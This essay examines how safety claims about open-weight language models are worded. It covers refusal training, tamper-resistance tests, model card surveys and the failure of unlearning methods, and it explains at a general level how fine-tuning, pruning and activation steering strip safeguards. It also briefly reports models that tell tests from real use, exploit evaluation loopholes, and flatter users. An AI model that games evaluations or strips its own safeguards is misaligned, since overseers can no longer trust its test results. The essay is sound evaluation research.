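# How to word safety claims about open-weight AI models

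## Open-weight models and the documents that describe their safety

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Most of the debate about such models concerns large language models (LLMs), which generate text, and the developers who publish them usually make some claim about their safety. For example, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) described a safeguard against using a model's knowledge to make weapons, and reported that attackers could not remove it even with thousands of steps of retraining. Four months later, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) reported rerunning three of the same attacks on the published model, five times each. In the best run of every attack, the model answered more than 60% of the biosecurity test questions correctly,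 close to its score before the safeguard was added. Random guessing would score 25%.

### What a developer trains and what it publishes

An LLM is a large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine the output for each input, and a capable model has billions of them. Developers set these numbers by training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes trillions of fragments of text and predicts each fragment from the ones before it. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Each adjustment is called a step. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove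 afterwards. If the training text covered dangerous pathogens or ways of breaking into computers, the weights will probably reflect it.

A model that has only been pretrained continues any text plausibly and has no particular tendency to decline requests. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of data, turns it into an assistant. In refusal training, which is one kind of fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or collects people's ratings of its answers and rewards the kind they preferred. The model then declines harmful requests much more often. It may still have the knowledge needed for a full answer, because the training changed how it responds to a type of request but did not necessarily change what it had already learned.

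Refusal is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so anyone who can continue the training can train it away. Qi and colleagues cite several studies in which a few steps of fine-tuning were enough to remove it. The person doing the fine-tuning need not intend any harm. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning on innocent data can bring out harmful behavior in models that were fairly safe when their developers released them.

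Filters work differently because they sit outside the weights. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks requests before they reach the main model, or answers before they reach the user, and blocks those it classes as harmful. Companies that run models on their own servers combine filters with refusal training and with rules of use, which they can enforce by closing accounts. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the weights. The developer may also offer a filter, but the model works without it.

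### What changes on release

Users of hosted models such as ChatGPT and Claude send requests to the company's servers and never hold the weights. If a safety claim about a hosted model turns out to be wrong, the company can repair the service. But a safety claim about an open-weight model concerns a file that other people will continue to hold, in versions its developer has never seen.

A misuser has every reason to remove the filters first. Casper and colleagues call them valuable to release with a model and trivial for its users to disable. A business that wants a well-behaved product will presumably leave them on, but a test result obtained with the filters running is no evidence of what happens when a user switches them off.

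Users can also change the weights themselves. According to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026), researchers there and at the non-profit FAR.AI were able to defeat the built-in safeguards of all 21 models they tested, which were among the most popular open-weight LLMs. People also share the models they have altered. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, had more than 6,000 models whose refusals had been removed by one particular method, up from about 600 in 2024. That count shows how easy the alteration has become, but it is a poor guide to harm because it may include models that hardly anyone uses.

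Hosted models have a milder version of the same weakness. Users find phrasings that get past refusals, and some companies let customers fine-tune a model through the company's own interface. But the company can check who its customers are, search their traffic for signs of misuse and cut them off. A person running an open-weight model on a private computer sends nothing back to the developer, so the developer learns of a failed safeguard from researchers or the press, if at all.

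A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote about it. If someone had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and taken down the old one, but every existing copy of the old one would have kept working. So would derivative models, which other people make from the original by fine-tuning, merging or compressing it. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency, lists the ease of distributing derivative models among the reasons why open weights might increase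 the risk from biological and chemical weapons.

Nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model, so the tests before release matter more than they do for a hosted model. But these tests have become less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected until after deployment.

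One response is to release models more slowly. Casper and colleagues describe staged deployment, in which a developer first gives access to a limited group, watches what happens and adjusts the safeguards while it still can. The Chinese company Z.ai did something similar in August 2026, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It announced that it would hold back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It is unclear whether two weeks is long enough. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly, so there was no agreed standard for the model to meet before release.

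### Where the claims appear and who reads them

The fullest account of a model's safety is normally in a technical report or research paper, which describes how the tests went. Few people besides other researchers read it to the end. Far more people, including officials and journalists, read the abstract, the paper's opening paragraph. A launch post on the company's website is mainly for customers and the press. Engineers choosing a model are more likely to start from the repository page, where they download the weights and usually find the model card, which describes the model's uses, tests and limits.

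*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model card, a one-to-two-page record to accompany each released model, when there was no standard way to document trained models. Its outline had nine sections, from model details and intended use to caveats and recommendations. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the paper illustrated the outline with cards for a smile detector and a detector of toxic language. None of the nine sections is about how a model behaves after someone else retrains it, which was not a pressing question for a smile detector.

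Model cards are supposed to serve developers, regulators and downstream users alike. "placeholder"

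## What a safety claim must specify, and what model cards say now

Suppose a model card contains the sentence "The model is safe." An engineer building a customer-service assistant may take it to mean that the model will not insult customers, while an official who works on biological weapons may take it to mean that the model cannot help anyone make one. Both readings are reasonable, but a test that supported the engineer's would be almost useless to the official.

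For both of them to understand the claim the same way, the developer has to specify the property, the object, the conditions of use, the threat model, the measure, the strength of the evidence and the date.

### The parts of a claim

The property can be something the model knows, something it is able to do, or something it tends to do. Refusal training changes a tendency, so a developer who has done only refusal training can write that the model "usually declines" but not that it "does not know". A developer who correctly says that a model is ignorant of a subject may still be wrong to say that it is unable to help with it. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that was ignorant about biological threats could still answer questions about them effectively when the researchers gave it a text containing the answer, such as a scientific paper.

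The object of a safety claim is the thing that has the claimed property, which may be a particular set of weights, a hosted system or a derivative model. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a hosted model that xAI trained on examples of correct refusals. In its API for software developers, xAI also adds a fixed instruction about the safety policy and filters what users send. A refusal rate for that API would reflect the training, the instruction and the filters together, not the weights alone.

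Even a model's name may not identify which version a claim is about. The French company Mistral opened a public preview of its model Large 4 in October 2026. It published the weights later that month, after three weeks of extra training that raised the model's coding and cyber defence scores, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Tests of the preview were therefore run on different weights from the ones Mistral published.

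The conditions of use include the language, the length of the conversation, the tools the model can call and the job it is doing. *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards*, from the digital-safety research institute DSRI, identifies the missing section as the documentation of use cases. DSRI was adding one to a card for OLMo, a language model from the non-profit Ai2, combined with a filter called WildGuard. Attendees at the hacker conference DEF CON were going to look for flaws in the combination, and without the use cases they would have had trouble deciding what counted as a flaw. For example, a graphic description of a wound is a bad answer from a children's tutor but may be the right one from a reference tool for surgeons.

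A threat model states who might attack and what access, tools, data and budget they would have. The engineer faces a bored or angry customer who can only type. The official may face a trained team with its own hardware, and for an open-weight model most needs to know whether the developer assumed that this team could change the weights. If the developer leaves out the threat model, each reader will probably assume that the claim covers the attacker they face.

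The measure is what the testers counted and how they decided what to count. Qi and colleagues describe accuracy on their multiple-choice biosecurity questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. A model could presumably do badly on these questions and still give someone in a laboratory some help, or do well and give no help.

The strength of the evidence depends on how many tests the developer ran, how much the results varied and whether anyone outside the company repeated the tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), which found that only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Ulurmak and Kurban treat a company's own safety document as authoritative on which tests the company says it ran, but not as independent evidence that its model is safer than another.

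The date matters because the weights stay the same after release while attack methods improve and spread. If a developer wrote in 2024 that nobody had managed to remove a safeguard, the claim may have been true then, but someone who reads it on the repository page in 2026 cannot tell whether anyone has tried since.

With every part filled in, the engineer's reading of "the model is safe" might become: "In October 2026 we ran the released weights, unmodified and without a filter, on 1,000 abusive customer messages in English, once each. Two of our staff read the replies and found insults in four." This version is longer and less reassuring, but the engineer can now judge whether four in a thousand is acceptable, and the official can see that the claim doesn't cover weapons.

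### Average-case safety and worst-case security

The engineer and the official also need different kinds of assurance. Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case safety from worst-case security. Average-case safety covers ordinary users, including the risk that one accidentally removes a safeguard while adapting the model. Worst-case security is about whether any attacker can remove it on purpose.

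A 99% refusal rate may be excellent for a customer-service assistant, but it is much less reassuring if the remaining 1% contains usable instructions for a weapon, because an attacker can keep asking until one request succeeds. For harms this severe, Qi and colleagues argue, failing to stop a determined attacker amounts to failing to prevent the harm. They also note that a safeguard may make attacks harder on average, which has some value, without improving worst-case security at all.

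No developer can test every way of changing a model's weights. Attackers can fine-tune them, delete some of them or combine them with another model's, and each approach has many variations. No set of tests can therefore support an unqualified claim that a safeguard is durable. Qi and colleagues propose that developers instead describe a limited threat model and test thoroughly within it.

Their example is a safe with a TL-15 rating, which can withstand an expert attacker with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it is so limited. Buyers shouldn't expect the safe to hold forever or to survive other tools, but they can decide whether 15 minutes is enough for an alarm to sound and a guard to arrive.

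A safeguard in an open-weight model could have a rating of the same form, but it would be less useful to the person relying on it, because no guard is coming to stop the attack. Someone who has downloaded a model can work on it for 15 minutes or for six months, so a time limit only measures how much effort the attack takes. The damage can also spread further than the contents of one safe, since a person who removes a model's safeguards can upload the result for everyone else.

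The unit used to measure an attacker's effort also matters. Developers often count fine-tuning steps, which can make an attack sound harder than it is. Casper and colleagues point out that several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. "Withstood 5,000 steps" and "withstood a few minutes' work costing $30" could describe the same test, but I doubt many officials would find them equally impressive. The TL-15 rating avoids this problem because it measures effort in minutes, a unit everyone understands.

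### When a later finding contradicts a claim

A later finding contradicts a safety claim only if it falls within the claim's scope. A finding outside that scope shows that the claim was narrow, and if nobody can tell whether a finding is in scope, the claim was vague.

Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that their safeguard resisted fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues contradicted that claim by re-testing the safeguard, deliberately using only fine-tuning attacks. They also used only fine-tuning against RepNoise, another safeguard, because its developers had assumed an attacker who would only fine-tune the model. If someone defeated RepNoise by pruning, which means deleting selected weights, that would be worth knowing and might be a good reason not to rely on it, but it would not contradict the developers, who never claimed to have stopped pruning. RepNoise's developers had also disclosed that sufficiently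 aggressive fine-tuning could break the safeguard, so a paper reporting only that would have repeated their own caveat.

The same finding can contradict one safety claim but not another. When the Waterloo and FAR.AI researchers removed a model's safeguards, they disproved any claim by its developer that the safeguards could not be removed, but a claim that the unmodified model refused most harmful requests may still be accurate.

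This rule could reward vagueness, since a developer who never specifies anything can never be proved wrong. A vague claim such as "The model is safe" should therefore get no credit for never having been refuted, because a claim that no test could count against is also one that no test can support.

Developers also describe the same model in several places, often with different qualifications. A technical report may limit a claim to one kind of attack while the launch post repeats the claim without the limit. The fair approach is to judge each document by its own words. A successful attack of another kind would contradict the launch post but not the report. A caveat deep in the report doesn't excuse the launch post, because thousands of people read the post without seeing the caveat.

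A claim that researchers broke a model's safeguards needs as much detail as a claim that the model is safe. When Ulurmak and Kurban recorded an attack for their survey, they noted the model, the method of judging success, the attacker's access and the number of attempts allowed. If a paper lacked those details, they kept only a narrower claim and left out the reported figure. They did not treat a high success rate as stronger evidence if the number of attempts was unclear.

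### Whether a model can be safe by itself

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that safety is not a property of a model. Whether an output does harm depends on who uses it and for what, which the model usually has no information about. For example, a marketer and a fraudster could both request a persuasive email with a link in it and receive identical text. On this view, building a model that nobody can misuse is close to impossible, and most defenses belong outside the model, for example in email scanners.

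If they are right that safety is not a property of a model, adding detail to "the model is safe" will not fix the claim.

One reply is that the developer of an open-weight model has little else to offer, because moderation, monitoring and access controls no longer apply, as Qi and colleagues observe. This is a good answer to anyone who would leave safety to the developer's own filters, but a weaker one to Narayanan and Kapoor, because an email scanner run by the recipient's employer works equally well whether the fraudster used a hosted model or a downloaded one.

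A better reply, I think, separates the properties.

Developers can state whether a given set of weights scores above chance on a given biosecurity test after a given amount of fine-tuning. Unlike whether an email is harmful, this doesn't depend on the setting, so the claim is about the model alone and other people can check it. The score doesn't show how much safer the world is as a result, because that depends on what else an attacker could find in a library or get from another model. So Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a strong reason not to call a set of weights "safe", but not a reason to stop measuring them.

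### What developers of popular models have reported

Two surveys indicate how much of this information developers publish. Casper and colleagues looked at technical reports and model cards. Using Hugging Face's download figures from October 15, 2025, they picked the ten most downloaded organizations that had released general-purpose models that year, and took the most popular model or model family from each. They recorded whether the documents mentioned each of five kinds of safeguard, and whether the mention was a few sentences, a paragraph or a whole section long.

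Casper and colleagues found that the documentation for six of the ten models mentioned curating training data for safety. Alibaba wrote one to three sentences on it for Qwen3, as did Google for Gemma 3, while IBM included a dedicated section for Granite 3.3. Only OpenAI reported testing the effects of tampering with its model, gpt-oss. No developer mentioned staged deployment, methods of tracing a model after release or training for tamper resistance. For four models, including DeepSeek-R1, Casper and colleagues found no mention of any of these five practices.

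They also examined image and video generators that earlier research had linked to deepfakes. They give the number of these as five in the text but list six in the table. Two of them, FLUX and Wan, came with a brief mention of data curation, but none came with any information about the other four safeguards.

The "six of the ten" figure supports only limited conclusions. Some of the six were describing the data they used for later safety training, which is different from keeping dangerous material out of pretraining. The survey also covered only safeguards particularly relevant to open weights, so it left out ordinary refusal training and separate filters, even though several of the companies had published filters to go with their models.

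Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" does not mean "not implemented". They suggest that developers may not be using these methods, may be using them without reporting it, or may be waiting for methods that work. Unreported use seems least likely for tamper resistance, which developers would have reason to advertise. It is more plausible for data curation, since a company might have commercial or legal reasons to keep quiet about its training data.

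The second survey is much larger and less detailed. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) analyzed the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. They searched the cards for safety-related keywords drawn from a list of risks by NIST, the US standards agency. They also checked for licenses and for acceptable use policies, which list prohibited uses.

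| What Chae and colleagues looked for | Models out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An explicit license | 425 | 85.0% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The reported share of models with a use policy depends heavily on how Alibaba's Qwen models are counted. Alibaba had announced a usage policy for them, but Chae and colleagues did not count it because neither the cards nor the licenses referred to it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so counting them would have raised the share from 21% to about 40%. Excluding them seems right for a study of what readers can learn from a card, but it means that 21% understates the share of models for which a policy exists. A use policy is a rule for people and offers no evidence about how a model behaves.

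The most common keywords concerned information security (288 models) and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (256 models). The number of keywords in a card depended mainly on the model's developer. Meta's and Google's cards had more, and Qwen's had fewer. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation.

A keyword count cannot show whether a statement is true, or even whether it is a claim. A statement that the developer has not tested for biological risks presumably adds as much to the count as a report of a year of testing. Nearly a fifth of the 500 models also came from one family, so they do not represent 500 independent decisions.

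Chae and colleagues found that the safety sections of model cards often relied on general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing the tests, the failures or the conditions under which safety got worse. That warning is true of every language model, and no later finding could contradict it. They also found that developers rarely disclosed in any standard way whether they had trained a model on another model's outputs, so users cannot tell where its refusal behavior came from. To address these gaps, they propose a separate safety card.

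### The wording of recent releases

Newer documents contain more specific statements, but the level of detail varies. The table below quotes two late-2026 launch posts, an NVIDIA model card and an earlier OpenAI report, and lists which parts of a claim each quotation and its surrounding text supply. The last column applies only to each passage, since the developer may give the missing parts elsewhere. Amazon's entry is a performance claim, included for comparison.

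| Developer and model | Words | Parts supplied | Parts the passage leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Large 4 | "Safety has improved alongside capability" | Object, date | Property, conditions, threat model, measure |
| Mistral, Large 4 | "an average refusal rate of 96.6% on malicious cyber requests" | Property (a tendency), object, measure, date | Threat model, number of attempts, variation between runs |
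| NVIDIA, open model | "a required >=95% overall score" | Measure, pass mark, one condition of use | Score achieved, threat model |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard | "to classify content against a provided policy" | Object, intended use | Property, threat model, measure |
| Amazon, Ergo | "Terminal-Bench 4.0: 46.2%, #1 U.S. open-weights" | Property (an ability), object, measure, who ran the test, date | Variation between runs |

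Mistral's two statements come from the same paragraph of its announcement, and the second is far better than the first. The refusal rate is an average over the cyber-related requests in three named benchmarks. In Mistral's chart, the preview scores 95% and the released model 97%, so safety improved by about two percentage points on this measure. Mistral calls the result "the highest we measure among open models", which properly limits the comparison to models it measured. The closest of these, Kimi K3, scored 94%. Whether a three-point gap means much depends on the number of requests and how much the results vary between runs.

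"Safety has improved alongside capability" describes how the model tends to behave on average, not how secure it is against attack. During the same three weeks of training, Mistral also improved the model's coding and its work on software vulnerabilities. If someone trains the refusals away, most of those skills will probably remain. The new version may therefore be safer than the preview for ordinary users but more dangerous in the hands of a determined attacker. The claim covers only the first possibility, but a hurried reader could easily take it to rule out the second.

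OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes models for sorting content according to a written policy. OpenAI recommends that use and advises against making the models the core of a product. If a business used one as a general chatbot and got bad results, it would learn something about the chatbot, but the results would not contradict OpenAI's recommendation. The report also names the underlying gpt-oss models as the baseline for its safety tests.

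Companies' performance claims show that they can be more precise. In its launch post for Ergo, Amazon (2026) names the metric for each benchmark and marks which results came from independently run public leaderboards and which from its own tests, so customers can see how many of the results depend on trusting Amazon. Companies could mark refusal rates the same way.

NVIDIA's card is the most exact of the group about what a model had to achieve. The model had to score at least 95% across 13 categories of harmful content, with no failures in the category for sexual content involving minors. NVIDIA ran its safety tests with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on and again with it switched off. But the card reports all this in a field meant for what NVIDIA did about illegal or harmful material when collecting and processing the training data. Tests of the finished model's answers cannot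 establish what was in that data, although a keyword search would count the field as filled in.

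## Claims that knowledge was removed, erased or unlearned

NVIDIA's card used a model's answers as evidence about its training data. Claims that a model has lost dangerous knowledge often rest on a similar inference, from the model's answers to what its weights contain. A developer alters a finished model and announces that the knowledge is gone because the model fails a test it used to pass. The knowledge may be gone, but the model may also fail because something now stops it from using what it knows. Anyone who has the weights can look for that obstacle and remove it.

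### Removal and suppression

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) separates two goals that are both called unlearning: removal, which eliminates the effect of chosen training data on a model's weights, and suppression, which makes chosen content less likely to appear in the model's outputs. A developer could achieve either one without the other.

Unlearning research began as an attempt to remove the effects of specific training data from a model. EU law gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data, and from about 2016 researchers asked how a company could honor such a request after training a model on the data. The surest way is to delete the data and train a new model from scratch. For an LLM this means paying for pretraining again, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. Some methods require organizing the training in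 advance so that a deletion affects only part of it, but a developer cannot apply these to a model that already exists. Others adjust the finished weights, with a proof that the result is close to a retrained model. Nearly all of these proofs are for simpler models, such as ones that sort pictures into categories.

A database row is easy to delete because it is stored in one known place. In a neural network, training spreads the effect of each document over a great many weights, so nobody can point to the ones that hold a particular sentence. It can also be unclear what to delete. A developer can find a scientific paper in a training set and leave it out. But "how to synthesize a toxic molecule", an example from Bogen and colleagues, is not a single item in the training set. A model may piece it together from many documents, most of them harmless on their own.

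Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer a strict definition of successful unlearning. Suppose one model were trained in our world, where the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and another in a world where it was founded in 1949, and the unlearning method were then applied to both. If the method removed the fact, nobody could tell from the weights which model came from which world. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning method, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The definition only works for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

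Most LLM unlearning methods are forms of suppression. They change a trained model so that certain outputs become less likely, but they don't guarantee anything about what the weights still contain. Bogen and colleagues think these methods are more like alignment training than forgetting.

If a law or a contract requires a model to be free of certain data, suppressing that data in the model's outputs is not enough. Removing data doesn't guarantee suppression either. Bogen and colleagues use the image generator CommonCanvas to illustrate how a model can still generate a character after its developer has left out the official pictures. CommonCanvas's training data had no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, only personal photographs in which the character appears.

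Testers see a sample of a model's outputs, in response to prompts they chose, and infer from them what the weights contain. They may miss knowledge that none of their prompts brought out, or credit the model with knowledge it lacks if a prompt supplied the missing facts. Outputs alone can support the statement "The model did not answer our questions", but "The model does not know" is a claim about the weights and needs further evidence.

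### How a typical unlearning method works

Unlearning usually requires two collections of text. The forget set covers the subject the model should lose, and the retain set covers what it should keep. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built a biology forget set from research papers related to dangerous pathogens and used general Wikipedia articles as the retain set.

When a model reads a passage, each layer turns the passage into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and passes it to the next layer. Li and colleagues start with two identical copies of the model and train one while keeping the other frozen.

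For a passage from the forget set, they take the frozen copy's representation at one layer and add a large push in some direction. The result is a target. They then measure how far the changing copy's representation is from the target, and this distance is the forget loss. For a passage from the retain set, the target is simply the frozen copy's own representation, and the distance from it is the retain loss. The training adjusts the weights to make the sum of the two as small as possible:

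loss = ‖new(f) − (old(f) + c·d)‖² + α·‖new(r) − old(r)‖²

f is a forget passage, r is a retain passage, and "old" and "new" are the representations in the frozen and changing copies. The push has direction d and size c, and a larger α makes the training protect everything outside the forget set more strongly. After enough training steps, a passage about dangerous pathogens produces numbers that the later layers cannot use, while a passage about medieval France produces nearly the same numbers as before.

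*The WMDP Benchmark* exists in two versions. In one, the method is called CUT, and the direction d is the difference between the model's representations of being a novice and being an expert in a subject. In the conference proceedings version, the method is called RMU and pushes the representations toward random noise instead. The loss in both versions measures how far the representations have moved, not whether the model still holds the knowledge.

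### What a chance score can mean

Li and colleagues also published the test that most later work has used. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry in the conference version and 4,157 in the other. Experts wrote them to be close to dangerous knowledge without containing the most sensitive parts. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The tester compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and counts the most probable letter as its answer. Because the model doesn't have to write a reply, it cannot pass or fail by refusing.

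On this test, CUT lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, and its cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But it did much worse on MMLU's questions about virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the knowledge CUT was meant to remove.

A model that scores about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test may lack the knowledge being tested, or it may have the knowledge and still answer at random. The score alone can't distinguish these cases, and a method that scrambles the model's representations could produce either one.

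Qi and colleagues found a model of the second kind. An early version of the safeguarded model from Tamirisa and colleagues scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format. Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's usual conversation format, let it write freely, and had people or another model identify its choice. The score rose above 45% with no change to the weights. The developers later released a second version, which did not show this jump.

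Li and colleagues checked whether the model still contained knowledge that a multiple-choice test would miss. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to pick out the right answers from the model's internal representations. The probes did little better than chance, which they took as "suggesting that CUT does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". Deeb and Roger point out that this evidence is weak, because probes read a model's internal activity and RMU works by disrupting that activity. Information could remain in the weights without showing up in the activity that the probes read.

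Testing on new questions also doesn't settle whether knowledge was removed. Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and the unlearned models did about as badly on these as on the public ones. This is good evidence that the effect covers the subject and not just the published questions. But a method that disrupts every answer about dangerous biology would give the same result as one that deletes the knowledge. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) lists testing on held-out datasets among the ways to verify removal, but such tests have the same limit. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which proposes a newer unlearning method, still evaluates it by accuracy on WMDP questions and uses MMLU to check other knowledge.

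### The Harry Potter model

Eldan and Russinovich (2023) made one of the earliest claims to have made an LLM forget something. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, they reported that with about one hour of computing on a single graphics processor, "we effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content". The model, Meta's Llama 2 7B, had taken more than 184,000 graphics-processor hours to pretrain.

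"Who's Harry Potter? Approximate Unlearning in LLMs" describes an attempt to make a language model forget the Harry Potter books. The researchers collected about 1,500 expressions specific to the books and replaced each with a generic one, so that Hogwarts became "Mystic Academy" and Quidditch became "Skyball". They had the model continue the generic text, adjusted its predictions to steer further away from the books, and then fine-tuned it to give those continuations after the original text. When asked who Harry Potter was, the fine-tuned model answered that he was a British actor, writer and director.

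The evaluation relied mainly on 300 prompts designed to draw out knowledge of the books. A score for familiarity fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while results on general benchmarks barely changed. Eldan and Russinovich called the unlearning "approximate" in their subtitle. They reported a few leaks, such as a list of fictional schools that included Hogwarts, and warned that their evaluation "could potentially be blind to more adversarial means of extracting information". They also published the model and invited others to find what they had missed.

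Other researchers tested the model. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, confirmed that it did well on the familiarity measure. But it answered questions about Harry Potter about as well as the original model, and its internal activity reflected the knowledge about as well too. The unlearning had also unintentionally removed some knowledge of related subjects. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reported that the model gave the facts very easily when asked in Russian. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) concludes in its subtitle that removing Harry Potter from an LLM "is harder than reported".

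The later tests contradict the sentence in the abstract, because a model that answers questions about the books as well as before has not lost the ability to recall them. They confirm the warning about extraction in the body of the paper. The abstract could accurately have said, "In response to 300 prompts, the fine-tuned model rarely produced details from the books."

### The WMDP method under a second examination

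The claims for the WMDP method mattered more because they concerned weapons. Li and colleagues wrote that unlearned models "lack the hazardous knowledge necessary to enable malicious users", even if someone gets past the models' refusals. The Center for AI Safety's web announcement, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, describes a method "which removes hazardous knowledge, while retaining general model capabilities".

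Li and colleagues designed the method mainly for hosted models and stated that it "does not prevent relearning of hazardous information in open source models". Someone who retrained the published model on the forget set and recovered the knowledge would therefore only have confirmed a limitation already disclosed in the paper.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested whether the published RMU model still contained the hazardous knowledge, using methods that could teach it little or none of that knowledge. On 1,273 biology questions, the original Zephyr model scored 64.4% and the RMU model 29.9%. (Guessing on that many questions nearly always gives between 22% and 28%, so "near chance" is more accurate than "chance".) Fine-tuning the RMU model on ten examples from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material, raised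 its score to 61.6%. General ability, as measured by MMLU, fell by less than two percentage points.

They also tested the model without changing its weights, altering only its internal activity while it ran. The score reached 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. This may be their most telling result. Such a small adjustment could hardly have supplied the answers to hundreds of biology questions, so the answers must already have been in the weights.

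For comparison, Łucki and colleagues trained another copy of Zephyr to refuse questions on the same subjects, without trying to remove knowledge. It scored 27.9% before the fine-tuning on ten examples and 57.0% after it. The copy trained to unlearn the knowledge regained slightly more than the copy trained to refuse.

### The unrelated-data test

Qi and colleagues' criterion is that if a model has truly lost a piece of knowledge, training it on data that does not contain that knowledge should not bring it back.

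RepNoise's developers wrote that it "works by removing information about harmful representations". Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the published RepNoise model on 100 examples that contained no harmful questions or answers, and it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. Those examples cannot have taught it the answers, so RepNoise seems to have changed the model's access to them rather than removed them.

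Test results of this kind are easier to compare as a recovery fraction, the share of the lost score that returns:

recovery fraction = (score after retraining − unlearned score) ÷ (original score − unlearned score)

A fraction of 0 means retraining restored nothing, and 1 means it restored everything. For the RMU model retrained on the ten examples, the fraction is (61.6 − 29.9) ÷ (64.4 − 29.9), or 31.7 ÷ 34.5, which is about 0.92. For the model that had only learned to refuse, it is about 0.80. Łucki and colleagues also tested NPO, an unlearning method that trains the model directly against the unwanted answers. Its fraction was about 0.66, but NPO had lowered the model's MMLU score by six points, compared with one point for RMU.

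If unlearning lowered the score by only a few points, the fraction's denominator is small and random variation can change the result a lot. Łucki and colleagues concentrated on biology for a similar reason, since the gap on the cybersecurity questions was much smaller. The fraction also depends on how hard the testers tried. A low value after one mild attempt shows very little, so a developer should report the highest value that any attempt produced.

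Deeb and Roger use a different figure, the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's score after retraining divided by the original model's score after the same retraining. Retraining both models is a good idea because retraining might slightly improve any model. But the recovery rate is above zero even if the unlearned model is still guessing after retraining. If guessing scores 25% and the original model scores 65%, the recovery rate is 38%.

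### Whether the model could have worked it out again

A reasonable objection is that the knowledge may really have been gone and the model reconstructed it. Someone who has forgotten a theorem can often derive it again after a glance at a related one.

The objection has some force against the ten-example result. The retain set for that result was general biology, which Łucki and colleagues call unrelated because it excludes the hazardous material by design, though a biologist would probably call it closely related. Li and colleagues had prepared subject-specific retain sets but used Wikipedia instead, because unlearning worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set and didn't reteach what the model was supposed to lose. Still, ten passages are very little material from which to reconstruct the answers to hundreds of specialist questions, and the objection cannot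 explain the result that Łucki and colleagues got without changing any weights.

Deeb and Roger designed their test to rule out reconstruction. They chose independent facts, such as the years of various twentieth-century events, so knowing one fact is little help with another. They applied an unlearning method to all of the facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. If the model's score on that fifth recovers, those facts must have survived the unlearning.

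For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods tested, including RMU, as long as the unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact. Converting this rate to a recovery fraction requires the original and unlearned scores. If those were 65% and 25%, for instance, a rate of 88% would be a fraction of about 0.8.

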